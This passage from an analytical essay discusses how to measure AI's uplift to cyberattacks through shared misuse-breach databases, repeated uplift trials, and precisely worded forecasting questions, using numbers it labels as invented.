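AI companies know who their banned users tried to attack, while insurers, incident responders and CISA know who suffered a breach. After its trial, RAND recommended that AI companies and threat intelligence teams build a shared database to link AI misuse to malicious activity. Aguirre and colleagues call for it to be "widely accessible".

In the most useful version, someone would match the organisations named in banned users' logs to the organisations that suffered breaches soon afterwards. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

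| Organisations | Number | Breaches reported within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of banned AI users | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Similar organisations that weren't targets | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Other attackers would have breached some of the 50 anyway. If the 1,000 targets were breached at the same 1% rate as similar organisations, that would be about ten, which leaves 40 successes, or 4% of the targets. If only half of all breaches get reported, the true rate is 8%. This estimate would be far better than anything in the public record.

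The success rate of attackers who use AI would still not measure AI's uplift. To estimate uplift, researchers could take each attacker's list of planned targets and compare the attacker's success rate before and after an AI company's ban, as Anthropic and Microsoft could do for the Russian hotel campaign. A database would let researchers do this for hundreds of attackers at once. The comparison would be imperfect because AI companies may warn the remaining targets, which would also lower the attacker's success rate. Researchers would have to record who got a warning.

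Privacy is a serious obstacle. A company that has hidden a breach from its customers won't want its name in a shared file, and an AI company's logs can contain stolen data. Replacing each name with a scrambled code doesn't help much, because anyone could scramble a list of all known companies and look for the same codes. A trusted body could do the matching and publish only totals. Another solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties count the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Either would be safer than a widely accessible list of cases, but outsiders would have fewer details to check.

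Legal protection for sharing data is also uncertain. An American law from 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress extended it only to 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that business groups were asking for another ten years in November 2026. A company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent database if the protection may lapse. Even a long renewal might not cover sharing users' chatbot conversations for statistical purposes.

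Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a related institution, an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool signs of attacks by AI agents. Its purpose would be to detect and stop attacks, but it would also improve the statistics, because an attacker who uses both ChatGPT and Claude would count once instead of twice. The exchange is only a proposal, and their first recommendation is that governments and companies draw up plans for it.

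Neither system would include attackers whom no AI company had caught. If the best attackers also avoid bans, the success rate from a matching database could be too low. Forecasters would need honeypots or victims' reports to judge how many attackers are missing.

### Trials on a schedule

All these systems observe real attacks, which makes AI's own contribution hard to isolate. Trials can isolate it better, but a single trial goes out of date quickly. RAND has already rerun its challenges once with newer models. Rerunning them every few months would show how AI's contribution changes over time.

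The trend would be hard to interpret if the tasks kept changing. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts had anywhere from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants and covered topics from biology to software engineering. The solutions the researchers collected include shared libraries of standard tasks, agreed rules for what the control group may use, and saved versions of AI models that don't change during a study. Aguirre and colleagues also want standard measures of uplift for hacking, and want regulators to make AI developers report how much uplift their models provide.

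One of Paskov and colleagues' experts pointed out that people often confuse how well people use AI for a task today with how well they will use the same model after years of practice. Researchers could help separate the two by scheduling a repeat study in 2028, giving a saved 2026 model to new participants who had had two more years to get used to AI agents. If the new participants did better than the 2026 participants, the difference would come from the people, since the model hadn't changed.

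The tests also need active defenders, as RAND recommends, but human ones vary. A team of experts may be tired one day or have learned from the previous test. Automated defenders would be cheaper and more consistent, especially if the researchers saved a copy of each year's version. With invented success rates, a test might look like this:

| Attacker | Against 2026 defences | Against 2027 defences |
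|---|---|---|
| Skilled person without AI | 10% | 4% |
| 2026 agent | 20% | 10% |
| 2027 agent | 50% | 22% |

Agents' success rate would rise from 20% to 50% against a company that didn't update its defences, but only to 22% against one that did. Forecasters need to test new agents against both old and new defences, because many companies update slowly. They also need the row for people without AI. Against 2027 defences, the 2027 agent succeeds more than five times as often as the skilled person, so AI matters more than the small rise from 20% to 22% suggests.

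Fixed tasks eventually become too easy. RAND thinks its kind of challenge is already close to that point, and published solutions can end up in a new model's training data. Testers could run the old tasks and their replacements side by side for a while, as statisticians who measure inflation do with the prices of a disappearing product and its replacement. If an agent solves 95% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones, its two scores link the old scale to the new one, and later agents need to take only the new test. The link is rough, because the new tasks may require different skills.

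AISI is an obvious candidate to run such a programme because it commissioned RAND's trial and already tests new models on its own ranges. Running the agents would cost little, and most of the money would go on realistic networks, good defenders and people for the control group.

### Questions that have an answer

Better data would help forecasters only if they also asked questions that someone could settle. "Will AI-powered attacks double?" is a poor question because the answer depends on the source. For 2024 to 2025, the answer would be no based on CrowdStrike's 89% increase but yes based on Miessler's register, which went from 27 entries to 80. Verizon's report couldn't be used to answer it.

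The choice of source matters when judging how good forecasters are. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the doubling an 80% chance would score 0.04 with the register as the source and 0.64 with CrowdStrike. The second score is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 50%.

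A better question would define the event, name a source, fix the grade of evidence and allow for changes in reporting:

> Will the register *AI Hacking Incidents* list at least twice as many qualifying operations for 2027 as for 2026? An operation qualifies if the register grades it "confirmed", AI ran the attack autonomously or semi-autonomously, and at least one of its publishers also has an entry for the other year. Each year's count is the number of qualifying operations listed on 31 March of the following year, under the grading rules of 17 November 2026. If the rules have changed, two judges named in advance will apply the old ones. If the register has closed or the judges disagree, the question is cancelled.

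*AI Hacking Incidents* is a convenient source because its dataset has a date and its grades have public definitions. The date of each count matters because reports arrive late. If someone counted both years in March 2028, investigators would have had fifteen months to write up the attacks of late 2026 but only three for those of late 2027, so the growth between the two years would look too small.

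The rule about publishers prevents new reporting programmes from changing the answer. Suppose security firms that publish in both years describe a total of 40 qualifying operations each year, and a government agency that has never published before adds 45 in 2027. The raw count more than doubles, from 40 to 85, but the answer to the question is still no. The rule can't correct for better detection, or for a large firm that publishes one case in 2026 and 30 in 2027, so a "yes" would be evidence, but not proof, of more AI-run attacks.

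It also wouldn't show that attackers succeed more often, so forecasters should pair the original question with one about harm that can be answered without detecting AI use. For example, they could ask whether an insurer's breach claims per 1,000 policies will rise by at least half among companies it insured in both years. A forecaster who expects attackers to switch to agents without breaking into many more companies could reasonably give the first question a 70% chance and the second 15%. If both came true, they would be stronger evidence that AI contributed to the harm than either would be alone, though slow patching or a burst of new software flaws could still explain the rise in claims.

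The biology trial described earlier is a rare case in which forecasts of uplift were checked against a result. Both the experts and the forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed. The forecasts could be checked because Hong and colleagues had already fixed the tasks, the groups and the definition of success. RAND or AISI could collect forecasts in the same way before each new trial. Risk modellers could also predict quantities that someone counts, such as the number of ransom payments that Australian companies report, and then see how far off they were.

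Long-term forecasting questions need a plan for definitions that go out of date. By 2029 nearly every attacker may use an agent for something, and "semi-autonomous" may describe ordinary hacking. If the register's editors then adopt a stricter category, they should apply the old and new definitions side by side for at least a year. Otherwise the recorded number of AI-run attacks could halve overnight just because the definition changed.
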